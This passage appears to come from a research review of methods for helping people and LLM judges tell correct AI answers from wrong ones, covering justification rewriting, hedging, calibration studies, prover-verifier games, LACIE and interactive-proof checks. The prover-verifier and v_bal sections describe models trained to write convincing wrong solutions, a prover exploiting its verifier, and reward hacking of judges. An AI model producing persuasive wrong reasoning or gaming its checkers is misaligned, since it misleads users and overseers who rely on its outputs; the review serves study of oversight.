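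The table shows what each method does to an invented justification. The question is how many days January and February 1900 had in total, and the model's answer is 60. The right answer is 59, because a year ending in 00 is a leap year only if it is divisible by 400.

| Version | Justification |
|---|---|
| Original | It is important to note that January has 31 days. 1900 is divisible by 4, so it was a leap year and February had 29 days. As we can see, the total is 31 + 29 = 60 days. |
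| Structured | Step 1: January has 31 days. Step 2: 1900 ÷ 4 = 475, with no remainder. Step 3: So 1900 was a leap year. Step 4: So February had 29 days. Step 5: 31 + 29 = 60 days. |
| Professional | January comprises 31 days. Since 1900 is divisible by 4, it was a leap year; consequently, February comprised 29 days. It follows that the total is 31 + 29 = 60 days. |
| Simplified | January has 31 days. 1900 is divisible by 4, so February had 29. 31 + 29 = 60 days. |
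| Reflect-and-rephrase | January has 31 days. 1900 is divisible by 4, which suggests a leap year with 29 days in February. This step is uncertain, since years ending in 00 may follow another rule. If it holds, the total is 31 + 29 = 60 days. |
| Oracle-rephrase | January has 31 days. 1900 is divisible by 4, so it was a leap year (NOTE: 1900 was not a leap year, because it is not divisible by 400) and February had 29 days (NOTE: it had 28). The total is 31 + 29 = 60 days. |
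| Hedged | I believe January has 31 days. 1900 appears to have been a leap year, so February probably had 29 days. The total would then be 60 days, though I am not certain. |

### Changing only the style

The structured, professional and simplified rewrites are meant to make a justification easier to read without adding information. Zhu and colleagues had some reason to expect this to work, since an earlier experiment found that people catch more errors when reasoning is in a more readable format. The next table gives the change in v_bal for these three rewrites and the two methods that Zhu and colleagues devised. Each cell lists results for Llama, Tulu and OLMo, in that order.

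| Rewrite | GSM8K | MATH500 | MMLU | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structured | −0.047, −0.030, −0.017 | +0.012, −0.010, +0.030 | +0.037, +0.002, +0.013 | +0.022, +0.013, −0.014 |
| Professional | −0.040, −0.023, −0.015 | +0.028, −0.003, +0.026 | +0.029, +0.009, +0.019 | +0.009, −0.004, −0.011 |
| Simplified | −0.080, −0.059, −0.058 | +0.002, −0.017, +0.020 | +0.043, 0.000, +0.002 | +0.026, +0.002, −0.011 |
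| Reflect-and-rephrase | +0.027, +0.048, +0.083 | +0.040, +0.024, +0.061 | +0.036, 0.000, +0.006 | +0.007, −0.069, −0.027 |
| Oracle-rephrase | not reported | not reported | +0.086, +0.066, +0.045 | +0.069, +0.038, +0.026 |

On GSM8K, the school arithmetic problems, all nine style results are negative. Most of the decline comes from the FP cell, the wrong answers that judges accepted before they saw a justification. The score for this cell fell in all nine cases, by 0.13 on average, while the score for wrong answers that judges had first rejected hardly changed. Judges who had already missed an error were therefore even more likely to miss it after the rewrite.

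One possible reason is that a small model may repeat itself or jump between steps when it goes wrong, and a tidy rewrite removes these clues but keeps the mistake. On GSM8K, the simplified version also made judges worse at recognizing correct answers they had first rejected, by 0.10 on average, perhaps because it left out working that would have convinced them.

The effects on the other tests were smaller. On MMLU, none of the nine style results is negative, and for Llama the simplified version did slightly better than reflect-and-rephrase. Style rewriting can therefore help in some cases, but a developer couldn't predict which ones from these results.

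### Writing disagreements into the text

Reflect-and-rephrase uses the differences between a language model's repeated answers to the same question. The rewriting model receives the original response and several alternatives. It notes where they disagree, which reasoning seems more reliable and whether the original answer is likely to be right. It then rewrites the justification to reflect this assessment, keeping the final answer. The instructions forbid it to mention the alternatives, so the reader sees that a step is uncertain but not that, say, three other attempts out of five came to 59.

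This raised v_bal for all three models on both mathematics tests, by 0.024 to 0.083. The score rose by 0.11 on average in the FP cell, but by only 0.02 to 0.03 in each of the other three cells. Zhu and colleagues say that the gains are concentrated on wrong answers, which is true of the FP cell, but OLMo's gain on MATH500 came mostly from correct answers.

OLMo also gained the most on both tests, which may be because Tulu did the rewriting. Tulu is more accurate than OLMo at mathematics, and it was instructed to say which steps are wrong and what the correct steps might be. Some of the improvement could therefore come from having a more accurate model review the work, even without the alternative responses.

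On factual questions the method was unreliable, and on TruthfulQA it did harm, lowering the FP score by 0.10 for Llama, 0.23 for Tulu and 0.17 for OLMo. Zhu and colleagues suggest this is because calculations can be checked for inconsistencies, whereas each factual claim needs outside evidence. Another, simpler reason may be that TruthfulQA's questions elicit common misconceptions, so a model may well repeat the same false answer every time. If the model calls 1900 a leap year in every alternative, comparing them shows no disagreement, and the rewritten text may sound more confident than the original.

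Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, measured how well agreement alone predicts correctness. Fifty-three people on a graduate computer science course each drew 50 answers per question from models in OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family. On AIME, a mathematics competition, the rank correlation between the level of agreement and whether the most common answer was right ranged from 0.31 to 0.59. On GPQA Diamond, a set of four-option graduate-level science questions, it was only 0.20 to 0.38. The largest model gave the same answer at least 80% of the time in 77% of the GPQA cases, and 48% of those answers were wrong.

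So agreement was a better guide in mathematics for every model and prompt that Ding compared, which fits the pattern for reflect-and-rephrase. The number of possible answers is probably part of the reason. Wrong attempts at a question with four options often give the same answer, but an AIME answer can be any whole number from 0 to 999, so wrong attempts tend to differ.

### Adding a fact-checker's notes

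For factual questions, Zhu and colleagues brought in a stronger model. Oracle-rephrase has three steps:

1. Tulu3.1-8B extracts every claim in the justification that someone could check.
2. Claude-Sonnet-4.5 judges each claim as correct, incorrect or not verifiable, and explains why.
3. Tulu3.1-8B rewrites the justification with a visible note after each claim that Claude did not judge correct.

The "oracle" is Claude, which can be wrong but is far more knowledgeable than the three models it is checking. The notes raised v_bal for every model on both factual tests, by 0.026 to 0.086. The largest average gain was again in the FP cell (0.10), although OLMo's FP score on TruthfulQA did not change.

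With Claude's notes in the text, judges still accepted about 44% of the MMLU errors they had first accepted, and about 57% of those on TruthfulQA. Claude may have missed some false claims, and a justification's logic can also be wrong even when every fact in it is true. Tulu, an 8-billion-parameter model, may have failed to extract the crucial claim or to copy the note into the text. Or the judges may have read the note and accepted the answer anyway. Zhu and colleagues do not report how often each of these happened, and a developer would need those figures to know which part of the process to improve.

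### Better reasons or an added verdict?

Both successful methods add evidence about whether the answer is right. Zhu and colleagues point this out and conclude that changing the presentation is not enough without new information. But they have not shown that this information needs to be part of a justification.

A simple control would attach the evidence to the original text. For reflect-and-rephrase, judges could see the unchanged justification with a line such as "2 of 5 other attempts gave the same answer". For oracle-rephrase, the line could be "a fact-checker disputes one claim". Another group of judges could see the same line with no justification. If v_bal rose as much in these conditions, the improvement would be due to the second opinion rather than the rewriting. If the full rewrite did better, that would be evidence that pointing to the faulty step helps judges check it.

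This control is especially important for Oracle-rephrase because its instructions cover all the claims in a response and do not exclude the final answer. A note can therefore amount to "this answer is wrong". The judges reply only yes or no, without reasoning first, so an explicit note is an easy cue to follow.

Reflect-and-rephrase needs a second control. Unlike in the style rewrites, the rewriting model sees alternative responses and is also instructed to help readers judge the answer, make possible errors visible and avoid persuading. Running the same instructions without the alternative responses would separate the effect of the instructions from that of the extra information.

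The evidence could also be used to improve the answers themselves. Someone who has five attempts at a problem could return the most common answer, and someone who can call Claude-Sonnet-4.5 for every claim could ask it the original question. In an experiment on justifications, it makes sense to keep an answer that the evidence gives good reason to doubt, but in a product it would often be better to correct it. The notes would be most useful when the evidence casts doubt on an answer but doesn't show whether it is wrong.

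### How large are the gains compared with the noise?

The three v_bal scores mentioned earlier for the unmodified Tulu model on GSM8K range from 0.757 to 0.839. This unexplained spread of 0.082 is larger than ten of the twelve gains just described. The rewriting experiments start from the lowest of the three scores. After reflect-and-rephrase, Tulu reached 0.805, which is still below the highest score for its original justifications.

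The gains could still be real, since each one compares the same answers before and after rewriting. The spread between tables suggests instead that v_bal depends heavily on the particular set of responses. Reflect-and-rephrase also improved all six results in mathematics, and oracle-rephrase improved all six on factual questions. Six changes in the same direction would be unlikely by chance if they were independent, but these share the same questions, judges and rewriting model.

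The size of each gain is less certain, and the paper gives no error margins for the gains. Nearly all of Tulu's gain comes from a rise of 0.182 in the FP cell. Tulu gets about 24 of 200 GSM8K questions wrong. If half of those errors were in the FP cell, the rise would mean each judge caught about two more errors.

### Making uncertain answers sound uncertain

A less demanding approach is to rewrite an answer in hesitant language when the model has low confidence in it. Zhu and colleagues tried three measures of confidence: the average probability the model gave to the words of its response, a confidence score it stated when asked, and P(true), the probability it gave to "True" when asked whether its answer was correct. For each measure, they ranked the responses and rewrote the least confident ones to express uncertainty, varying the share rewritten from 0% to 100%.

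If confidence were a good guide to correctness, v_bal should peak at an intermediate share of hedged responses, when only the doubtful answers sound doubtful. In most cases it peaked at one of the extremes, usually when every response was hedged, and the gain was typically below 0.02. Even that gain is overstated, because the researchers picked the best share after seeing the scores, and the options included rewriting nothing, so the best result could not be worse than the original.

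Zhu and colleagues conclude that language models often do not know when they are wrong. But choosing by P(true) raised accuracy every time in their best-of-five test, so P(true) evidently carries some information about correctness, even though ranking several answers to one question differs from ranking answers to different questions.

Hedging worked much better in an experiment with people. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, showed answers and explanations from GPT-3.5, PaLM2 and GPT-4o to 301 participants. Each participant read 40 questions and estimated the probability that each answer was correct. The study, which appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in January 2025, compares these estimates with the model's internal confidence and defines two gaps between them.

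The *calibration gap* is the difference between how closely people's confidence and the model's confidence match the model's actual accuracy. To measure the mismatch, Steyvers and colleagues sort answers into bins by confidence and calculate the expected calibration error (ECE):

ECE = sum over bins of (answers in the bin ÷ all answers) × |average confidence − share correct|

An ECE of 0 means perfect calibration. If people are 90% confident in each answer in a set and 60% of the answers are right, the ECE is 0.30.

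The *discrimination gap* is the difference between how well people's confidence and the model's confidence separate correct answers from wrong ones. The area under the curve (AUC) measures this separation as the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer received higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Chance gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1. H − F also measures separation, but it uses yes-or-no verdicts instead of graded confidence.

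| | ECE: model | ECE: people, default explanations | ECE: people, matched wording | AUC: model | AUC: people, default explanations | AUC: people, matched wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, MMLU | 0.104 | 0.264 | 0.150 | 0.751 | 0.589 | 0.694 |
| PaLM2, MMLU | 0.154 | 0.291 | 0.225 | 0.746 | 0.602 | 0.652 |
| GPT-4o, trivia | 0.141 | 0.165 | 0.111 | 0.781 | 0.593 | 0.689 |

People who read the models' default explanations did only slightly better than chance at telling correct answers from wrong ones, although the models' own confidence was a much better indicator of which answers were correct. When the wording of the explanations matched that confidence, people's judgments moved closer to it for all three models.

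Nobody in the study read a full set of matched explanations. The researchers began the explanations with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", regardless of how confident the model was, and later kept only the judgments in which the wording happened to match the model's confidence. They also chose the cut-offs for low, medium and high confidence that gave the best results on the same data. For GPT-3.5, averaging over all the cut-offs they tried gives an AUC of 0.649 and an ECE of 0.203, a smaller improvement but still a clear one.

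In a further experiment with 81 people, GPT-3.5 and PaLM2 rewrote their existing explanations to sound either more sure or less sure, which is the closest match to the hedging that Zhu and colleagues tested. After the same filtering, AUC was 0.678 for GPT-3.5 and 0.689 for PaLM2, compared with 0.589 and 0.602 for their default explanations.

### Longer explanations, more confidence

Steyvers and colleagues also varied the length of the explanations. GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median of 115 words and its short ones 34, while a third version gave only the answer and the statement of confidence, in about nine words. People were more confident in answers with short explanations than in answers with none, and most confident in answers with long ones. But AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none, and the statistical analysis found moderate evidence of no real difference.

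This version without reasons is close to the control that the rewriting experiments lacked. It shows that the few words stating how sure the model was helped these participants tell correct answers from wrong ones, provided those words were accurate, and that the explanation itself did not help. Most participants had no expertise in the subjects, so they had little chance of checking the reasons.

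Recognizing doubtful answers did not help people choose better ones. Participants also chose their own answers to the multiple-choice questions, and matched wording did not make those choices more accurate. When they chose a different answer from the model's, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions.

### Why hedging helped people but not the judges

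One likely reason the results differ is the form of the verdict. Suppose a reader gives every answer a 90% chance of being correct, and hedging lowers this to 60% for the doubtful ones. AUC rises because wrong answers now tend to receive lower confidence, but a reader forced to say yes or no would still say yes to every answer. Zhu and colleagues' judges could say only yes or no, so a change like this would not affect v_bal.

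LLM judges also react to hedging differently from people. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) introduced *EMBER*, a test set containing answers to which GPT-4o had added phrases such as "I'm not sure". The judges could see the reference answer, so the phrases should not have mattered. But uncertain phrasing lowered Llama-3-8B's acceptance of GPT-4's correct answers from 95% to 48%, and of its wrong answers from 53% to 13%. The larger Llama-3-70B's acceptance rates fell by only 3 and 8 percentage points, respectively. Human judges based their decisions on whether the answer was correct.

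A judge that is less likely to accept hedged answers becomes stricter without gaining information about which answers are wrong. If the judge was too lenient, this can slightly raise both H − F and v_bal. That would explain why hedging every response did about as well as hedging only the least confident ones. It does not explain why targeted hedging did no better, since a judge that rejects hedged answers should benefit when those answers are more often wrong.

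The last possible explanation is the models' confidence. GPT-3.5, PaLM2 and GPT-4o had AUCs of about 0.75 to 0.78 on the questions Steyvers and colleagues used, and 0.73 to 0.85 on the larger sets they selected those questions from, so the selection did not create the effect. Zhu and colleagues do not report an AUC for their three small models. If it were close to 0.5, hedging by confidence could not help any reader. Asking people to rate the hedged texts from the v_bal experiments on a probability scale, and reporting the models' AUC, would show which of these explanations matters most.

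### Links and visible contradictions

Notes and hedges mark the answers readers should doubt, while links to sources let readers check answers themselves. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, links were the only addition that reduced acceptance of wrong answers while increasing acceptance of correct ones. Ratings from the same 308 participants help show why explanations did not have this effect. On a seven-point scale for how well a response justified its answer, explanations without links scored about the same whether the answer was correct (5.52) or wrong (5.51). Responses with links and no explanation scored 4.45 when the answer was correct and 3.90 when it was wrong.

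Adding an explanation to the links reduced their benefit somewhat. Acceptance of wrong answers rose from 68.2% with links alone to 76.9% with both, and acceptance of correct answers rose from 73.4% to 79.9%. Explanations without links produced a similar general increase in agreement.

Of the 308 participants, 189 never clicked on a link. When people did click, they accepted 81.7% of correct answers and 63.0% of wrong ones, compared with 74.8% and 75.8% when they did not. They also took about twice as long, 2.11 minutes per question instead of 1.08. People chose whether to click, so those who did may already have been more careful. The researchers had found that the links were real and relevant, which is not always true of the sources a chatbot supplies.

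When an explanation contradicted itself, people accepted 69.7% of wrong answers, only slightly fewer than the 73.2% they accepted with no explanation (averaged over responses with and without links). A visible contradiction therefore mostly cancelled the persuasive effect of having an explanation, which is a more limited effect than the comparison with consistent explanations suggests. None of the twelve explanations for correct answers contained a contradiction, so participants could have rejected every answer whose explanation had one without rejecting any correct answers, but they had no way of knowing this.

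Kim and colleagues propose automatically detecting and highlighting contradictions, but they did not test this. Reflect-and-rephrase does something similar with contradictions between responses. Kim and colleagues' preliminary study of 16 ChatGPT users gives some idea of how people might react. Participants trusted ChatGPT less when its answers to a question varied, and some became more confident when it repeated the same answer. These reactions would help users when a model's mistakes vary between attempts, but mislead them when it makes the same mistake every time.

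## Training models to write solutions that others can check

Developers can also train a model to write checkable justifications instead of rewriting them afterwards. The best-known attempt, OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024), began with a problem caused by rewarding a model only for correct final answers. When the researchers trained a model from the GPT-4 family this way on school arithmetic, it became much more accurate, but its solutions grew longer, solved the same problem several times over and eventually became largely unintelligible. People with little time to judge these solutions made nearly twice as many errors as they did with solutions from less heavily trained models, according to OpenAI's summary of the work, *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024).

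### The prover-verifier game

To keep the solutions legible, meaning easy to follow and check, Kirchner and colleagues had a large model write for a much smaller one. The large model is the *prover*. The small one, the *verifier*, had about a thousandth of the prover's computing power in its initial training, and it scores how likely each solution is to be correct. The prover's instructions give it one of two roles. The helpful prover should write correct solutions that convince the verifier, and the misleading or "sneaky" prover should write wrong ones that do. Training runs in rounds:

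1. The researchers train a verifier on equal numbers of correct and wrong solutions, taken from the original model and from the provers of earlier rounds.
2. They train the prover in both roles against that verifier, typically until its wrong solutions score as high as its correct ones.
3. They add the new solutions to the training data and start again with a fresh verifier.

Each new verifier is therefore trained on tricks that fooled the previous one. In one problem, Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna. An early misleading solution gets Shawna's age right but gives 5 × 9 as 36. A later one gives Shawna's age as 3 × 5 = 15 and her father's as 5 × 15 = 75. Its arithmetic is correct, so a reader has to go back to the question to find the mistake.

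Ideally, the verifier accepts every correct solution from the helpful prover and rejects every wrong solution that any prover of the same kind could write. In the terms used for human raters, H is 100% and F is 0%. This standard is stricter than v_bal, because v_bal counts only the mistakes a model actually makes.

The prover writes a batch of solutions for each problem. Its reward for each solution depends on how far that solution's score is above the batch average, a distance called *s* here.

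| Helpful prover's solution | Score above average | Score at or below average |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | +s | −1 |
| Wrong | −s | −1 |

For the misleading prover, the signs in the middle column are reversed. The helpful prover gets a large penalty for a very convincing wrong solution, so its reward depends on more than whether the verifier accepts its solutions. But its penalty is almost zero for a wrong solution that scores just above average, and a full point for an unconvincing one. Kirchner and colleagues chose this rule to put convincingness ahead of correctness, and it worked better in training than giving every wrong solution the same penalty. The verifier is rewarded only for ranking correct solutions above wrong ones.

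A verifier may do this well without finding errors. If the two provers write in different styles, it can learn to recognize the misleading prover's style, which doesn't help a reader. Late in the first round, a very small model could tell the two provers apart almost perfectly. By the last round, the small model did little better than chance, so the verifier could no longer rely on style alone.

### Did people check better too?

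Kirchner and colleagues gave 75 people 45 seconds to judge each solution, without calculators or scratch paper. They dropped four people who did no better than chance, and collected 15,983 judgments. Over the rounds, people judged the helpful prover's solutions more accurately and faster. Half the solutions from each version of the prover were wrong, so people could not have become more accurate just by accepting more solutions indiscriminately.

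The paper's abstract reports that people's accuracy rose when they judged the helpful prover's solutions and fell when they judged the misleading prover's. Half of the helpful prover's solutions in this test were wrong, so this is not a split between correct and wrong solutions. The paper doesn't report H and F separately, so the gain could have come from recognizing correct solutions, catching wrong ones, or both. By the end of training, people judged the helpful prover's solutions about as accurately as they had judged the original model's. The game therefore kept solutions from becoming harder to check, as they had under training for correctness alone, but it didn't make them easier to check than they were at the start.

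The result for the misleading prover comes from an earlier pilot with ten people, who had a minute per solution. Participants caught fewer of the prover's errors in later rounds. This is weak evidence that errors which fool a small model also fool people, because participants saw the rounds in order over a month. Practice should have made them better, but fatigue could explain the decline. Kirchner and colleagues call the pilot potentially flawed.

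The same pilot included a version that trained the prover only for acceptance, giving it no role and using the verifier's score as its reward. In each round, the prover eventually learned to exploit the verifier, and the researchers stopped when fewer than 20% of its answers were correct. Retraining the verifier generally made exploitation take longer, but people's accuracy did not change significantly over three rounds. This is weak support for rewarding correctness as well as acceptance, because it comes from the same ten people.

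The verifier's size also mattered. With an even smaller verifier, at one ten-thousandth of the prover's computing power, training became unstable and produced rambling text. With a verifier as large as the prover, solutions were accurate but hard to read. A developer who wants text that people can check would have to find a verifier that is weaker than the prover by roughly the right amount.

### The legibility tax

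OpenAI reports that the game achieved only about half the accuracy gain of training for correctness alone. This loss is called the *legibility tax*. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) puts accuracy at about 60% with the game and 80% without it. Kirchner and colleagues suspected that the tax arose because the model had to work out the answer and present it to a reader in the same text. They suggested having another model present the answer.

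Kim and Lee built such a system. They trained a solver, Llama-2-7b-chat, only for correctness and then froze it. A second copy of the model, the translator, learned to rewrite the solver's working for a small verifier while keeping the solver's final answer. A misleading translator was given the true answer and learned to argue for a different one. Both translators trained against the verifier for several rounds, unlike a rewriter that only follows a prompt.

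| Model | Accuracy on 1,024 arithmetic problems |
|---|---|
| Original Llama-2-7b-chat | 9.6% |
| Solver trained for correctness | 57.0% |
| Solver plus translator | 56.9% |
| Kim and Lee's version of the original game | 22.3% |

The loss of accuracy has disappeared, but this is little evidence about legibility, because the translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time and so accuracy could hardly have changed. The 22.3% figure is also a poor estimate of how much accuracy the original game loses, since Kim and Lee used a different model, changed the training method and stopped after four rounds. They acknowledge that their version could not reason before writing its proof, which may have caused much of the loss.

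How the translator learns to handle wrong answers matters more for error verifiability. Kim and Lee's reward is meant to penalize it for making a wrong answer convincing. But the reward also gives a flat penalty of 2 to any rewrite that scores at or below the average of its group. Each group has four rewrites, and their scores are standardized, so none can be more than about 1.7 above the average. When the solver is wrong, the translator therefore loses at most about 1.7 points for a convincing rewrite but 2 for an unconvincing one. The formula still favors persuasion in these cases, so any protection against convincing wrong answers has to come from the verifier.

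Kim and Lee did not test the rewrites on people, and one of their examples is discouraging. The problem is to find the total number of books a library lent over two days, given that it lent 42 yesterday and three times as many today. After eight rounds, the faithful translator gives yesterday's 42 and today's 3 × 42 = 126, then concludes "Answer: 168" without showing the addition. The misleading translator writes the same two steps and gives 126 as the answer. Because the reasons for the two answers are practically identical, a reader has to notice that the problem is to find the total and add the two numbers without help from either solution.

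### Training a model to sound as sure as it should

Trivia questions rarely have steps to check, so *LACIE* (Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal, 2024) instead trains how confident an answer sounds. A speaker model answers each question ten times. The researchers blank out the answer in each response, and a second model, the listener, accepts or rejects the response. They instruct the listener to pretend to know nothing about the world and judge only the phrasing.

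The researchers then compare the listener's verdicts with the answer key and rank the responses:

- Best: a correct answer the listener accepts, or a wrong one it rejects.
- Worse: a correct answer the listener rejects.
- Worst: a wrong answer the listener accepts.

LACIE trains the speaker to make the better response in each pair more likely. This trains for discrimination, because the ranking covers all four boxes of the two-by-two table and puts extra weight on avoiding false acceptance. Rewarding correct answers without a listener worked less well. For Mistral-7B, the listener's AUC was 0.54 before training, 0.58 after training for correctness alone and 0.74 after LACIE.

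Five people then judged answers from Mistral-7B before and after LACIE, presented as coming from a teammate in a trivia game. The researchers left out questions whose answers the participants already knew. The totals in the paper give these acceptance rates:

| | Correct answers accepted (H) | Wrong answers accepted (F) | H − F |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 31 of 37 (84%) | 32 of 42 (76%) | 8 points |
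| After training | 30 of 37 (81%) | 17 of 41 (41%) | 40 points |

Of these training methods, this one most clearly improved people's ability to tell correct answers from incorrect ones, though only five people took part. The results also show that a model listener can be a poor guide to whether people will accept fewer correct answers after training. The listener accepted 76% of correct answers before training and only 55% afterwards, whereas people accepted almost as many as before.

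Some of the improvement may come from the model declining to answer more often, since any refusals in the human test would count as wrong answers that people rightly rejected. On a larger test, the trained Mistral-7B declined to answer 25% of questions, up from 1% before training, and its overall accuracy fell from 55% to 45%. Its accuracy on the questions it answered hardly changed. Declining was often sensible, but the original model had correctly answered a third of the questions that the trained one declined.

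LACIE doesn't make a model's reasons easier to check, because the listener never sees the answer they are supposed to support. The trained speaker said it was 100% confident that the attack on Pearl Harbor came in December, with the rationale "Pearl Harbor. Duh." That helps a reader only if the model's confidence matches how likely it is to be right. If the model is confident in a false answer, this kind of training doesn't help the reader find the error.

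### Checks with a known chance of finding a mistake

In *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) ask what a person with limited time would need to safely accept a claim, even from a language model that will say anything to persuade them. The idea comes from interactive proofs in computer science, where a weak verifier questions a powerful but untrusted prover. The paper doesn't train a model.

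Suppose a model writes a conference schedule and claims that it has no conflicts. The organizer lists every requirement the schedule must meet, such as no speaker being in two sessions at once, then picks one at random and checks the relevant entries against the original records. If the list has 100 requirements and the schedule breaks at least one, each draw has at least a 1% chance of finding a broken one. The model cannot lower that chance by arguing well, because the schedule, the list and the records are all fixed before the draw. If the model revises the schedule, the organizer starts the review again.

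A passed check counts as evidence because it had this known chance of exposing a conflict. Questions that only ask for clarification don't provide such evidence, even when the replies are reassuring. Comparing the false figures in the gorilla paragraph with its conclusion wouldn't either, because the figures fit the conclusion.

People also make mistakes while checking. Let *q* be the highest chance that a false claim passes a check carried out properly, and *c* the lowest chance that the person carries it out properly. In the worst case, a botched check always passes a false claim, so the chance of passing is at most:

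1 − c × (1 − q)

The person rejects the claim at the first failed check and accepts it after enough passes for the product of these chances to fall to a chosen limit. Zhang and colleagues prove that, under this rule, the probability of accepting a false claim never exceeds that limit, whatever the model replies. The probability of accepting a true claim is at least the product, over all the checks, of the chance that the model supplies what the check needs and the chance that the person carries it out properly.

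In a small example with a limit of 5%, the model always supplies the right information. Each check has a 50% chance of exposing a false claim, as in a standard randomized test of whether two tables of numbers have been multiplied correctly.

| Checks carried out properly | A false claim passes one check | Passes needed | False claims accepted | True claims accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | at most 50.5% | 5 | at most 3.3% | at least 95% |
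| 90% | at most 55% | 6 | at most 2.8% | at least 53% |

The last two columns give an upper bound on F and a lower bound on H. More checking doesn't always improve a review. A slightly careless checker can still keep false claims out by requiring one more pass, but may then reject almost half of the true ones.

For the same reason, the method suits some claims much better than others. With 100 requirements and a person who is right 90% of the time, the organizer would need 332 passed checks to reach the 5% limit, so going through the list once would be far quicker. A faultless schedule would also have almost no guaranteed chance of passing all 332.

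In a worked comparison by Zhang and colleagues, five small checks meet a 5% limit on false acceptance, but one complete check does not. The upper bounds on false acceptance are 3.3% for the small checks and 6.2% for the complete check. The guaranteed acceptance rate for true claims is slightly lower with the small checks, at 91% against 94%. These figures depend on how demanding each task is assumed to be. When Zhang and colleagues halve the assumed burden of the complete check, it also meets the limit. Nobody has yet measured how reliably people carry out such checks.

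Zhang and colleagues also report simulations in which one language model questions another without any prescribed checks. On GPQA Diamond's science questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 accepted 67% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's correct first answers without a revision, and 15% of its wrong ones. On the harder Humanity's Last Exam, it accepted 25% of the correct answers and 32% of the wrong ones. Conversation alone can apparently leave a checker unable to tell right answers from wrong ones. Checks with a known detection rate are meant to prevent this.

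### Training on a verifiability score

As of 2026, nobody appears to have trained a model directly on v_bal or a similar score. LACIE comes closest, since it rewards correct verdicts on both correct and wrong answers. But unlike the score of Zhu and colleagues, LACIE and the prover-verifier games ignore what the checker would have decided from the answer alone, so they can reward a justification that did not affect the verdict.

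A model trained with v_bal as a reward could learn to use a phrase that leads three particular LLM judges to reject its doubtful answers but means nothing to a person. This would raise the score without helping readers tell correct answers from incorrect ones. Retraining the judges each round, as in the prover-verifier game, would make such phrases harder to exploit only if the new training data included answers that use them misleadingly. A test with people would still be necessary, preferably one that compares justifications for the same answers before and after training.

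## Reasoning traces and two-sided explanations on exam problems people could not solve

Many chatbots now show users the reasoning trace they produced while working on a question, or a summary of it. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (May 2026), Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati tested whether seeing either one helps people judge the answer. They also tested two kinds of explanation written afterwards, one arguing for the answer and one arguing both for and against it.

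The problems came from JEEBench, a set of 515 physics, chemistry and mathematics questions that Arora, Singh and Mausam (2023), in *Have LLMs Advanced Enough?*, took from the entrance exam for India's leading engineering institutes. Palod and colleagues recruited high-school graduates, who should be able to follow a worked solution but seldom produce one. A justification could make a real difference to such people, because someone who can solve the problem doesn't need it and someone who can't follow it can only judge it by its tone.

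About 25 people took part in each of five conditions, and each person judged eight answers, four of them wrong. They earned $3 plus 25 cents for each correct verdict. The 50% error rate was a design choice and doesn't reflect how accurate current models are. GPT-4 scored below 40% on these problems in 2023, but Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 336.2 out of 360 on the 2025 exam, according to Outlook Business' *Google's Gemini is IIT JEE Topper, Chinese AI Model Gets 4th Rank*. The best human candidate that year scored 332, according to IIT Kanpur's *jee advanced 2025 results*.

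One of the problems asks for the value of an integral, with four options, and the AI's answer is correct. In its long trace, the AI often reconsiders its work and checks several times whether a shortcut is valid. The summary keeps the main steps and omits the checks. The one-sided explanation gives a tidy derivation. The model that wrote it was told to explain why the answer is correct, and it was told the same thing when the answer was wrong. The two-sided explanation gives a similar derivation and then lists reasons for doubt. One is that the answer would be option B if one term came out as −1 instead of 1. Someone could make that mistake, but the AI did not. To benefit from the case against an answer, a reader has to tell possible mistakes like this from actual ones.

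### Why false trust depends on the test

Palod and colleagues' main measure is *false trust*, the share of accepted answers that are wrong. It resembles the false acceptance rate F, but F is a share of the wrong answers and false trust is a share of the accepted ones. If *w* is the share of wrong answers in the test, then:

false trust = F × w ÷ (F × w + H × (1 − w))

The table applies this formula to the experiment's acceptance rates, first with half the answers wrong, as in the experiment, and then with 10% wrong.

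| What people saw with the answer | F | False trust, half wrong | False trust, 10% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 54.2% | 47.3% | 9.1% |
| One-sided explanation | 58.0% | 43.9% | 8.0% |
| Two-sided explanation | 46.9% | 40.9% | 7.1% |
| Summary of the trace | 51.0% | 43.6% | 7.9% |
| Full trace | 54.0% | 41.9% | 7.4% |

With two-sided explanations, people accept 46.9% of the wrong answers in both cases, but false trust drops from 40.9% to 7.1% because there are fewer wrong answers. Users may well want to know how often an answer they accept will turn out wrong, but they can't learn that from false trust measured on a test where half the answers are wrong. That figure also can't be compared with false trust from a test with a different mix of right and wrong answers.

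One-sided explanations led people to accept more wrong answers (F rose from 54.2% to 58.0%), but false trust fell from 47.3% to 43.9% because acceptance of correct answers rose even more. False trust was lower with each of the four kinds of explanation than with no explanation.

### Full traces did as well as two-sided explanations

According to the abstract, traces and one-sided explanations are "persuasive but not informative", and only two-sided explanations help people tell correct answers from wrong ones. The acceptance rates don't support this conclusion. In the table below, H and F are the published figures, and the other columns are calculated from them.

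| What people saw with the answer | H | F | H − F | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 points | 0.16 | −0.18 |
| One-sided explanation | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 points | 0.44 | −0.42 |
| Two-sided explanation | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 points | 0.54 | −0.19 |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 points | 0.39 | −0.22 |
| Full trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 points | 0.57 | −0.39 |

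People who read the full trace separated correct from wrong answers as well as people who read two-sided explanations. Traces raised acceptance of correct answers (H) by almost 15 points and did not change acceptance of wrong answers (F). A merely persuasive text would have raised both. One-sided explanations fit that description a little better because they raised F, but they raised H by more than three times as much.

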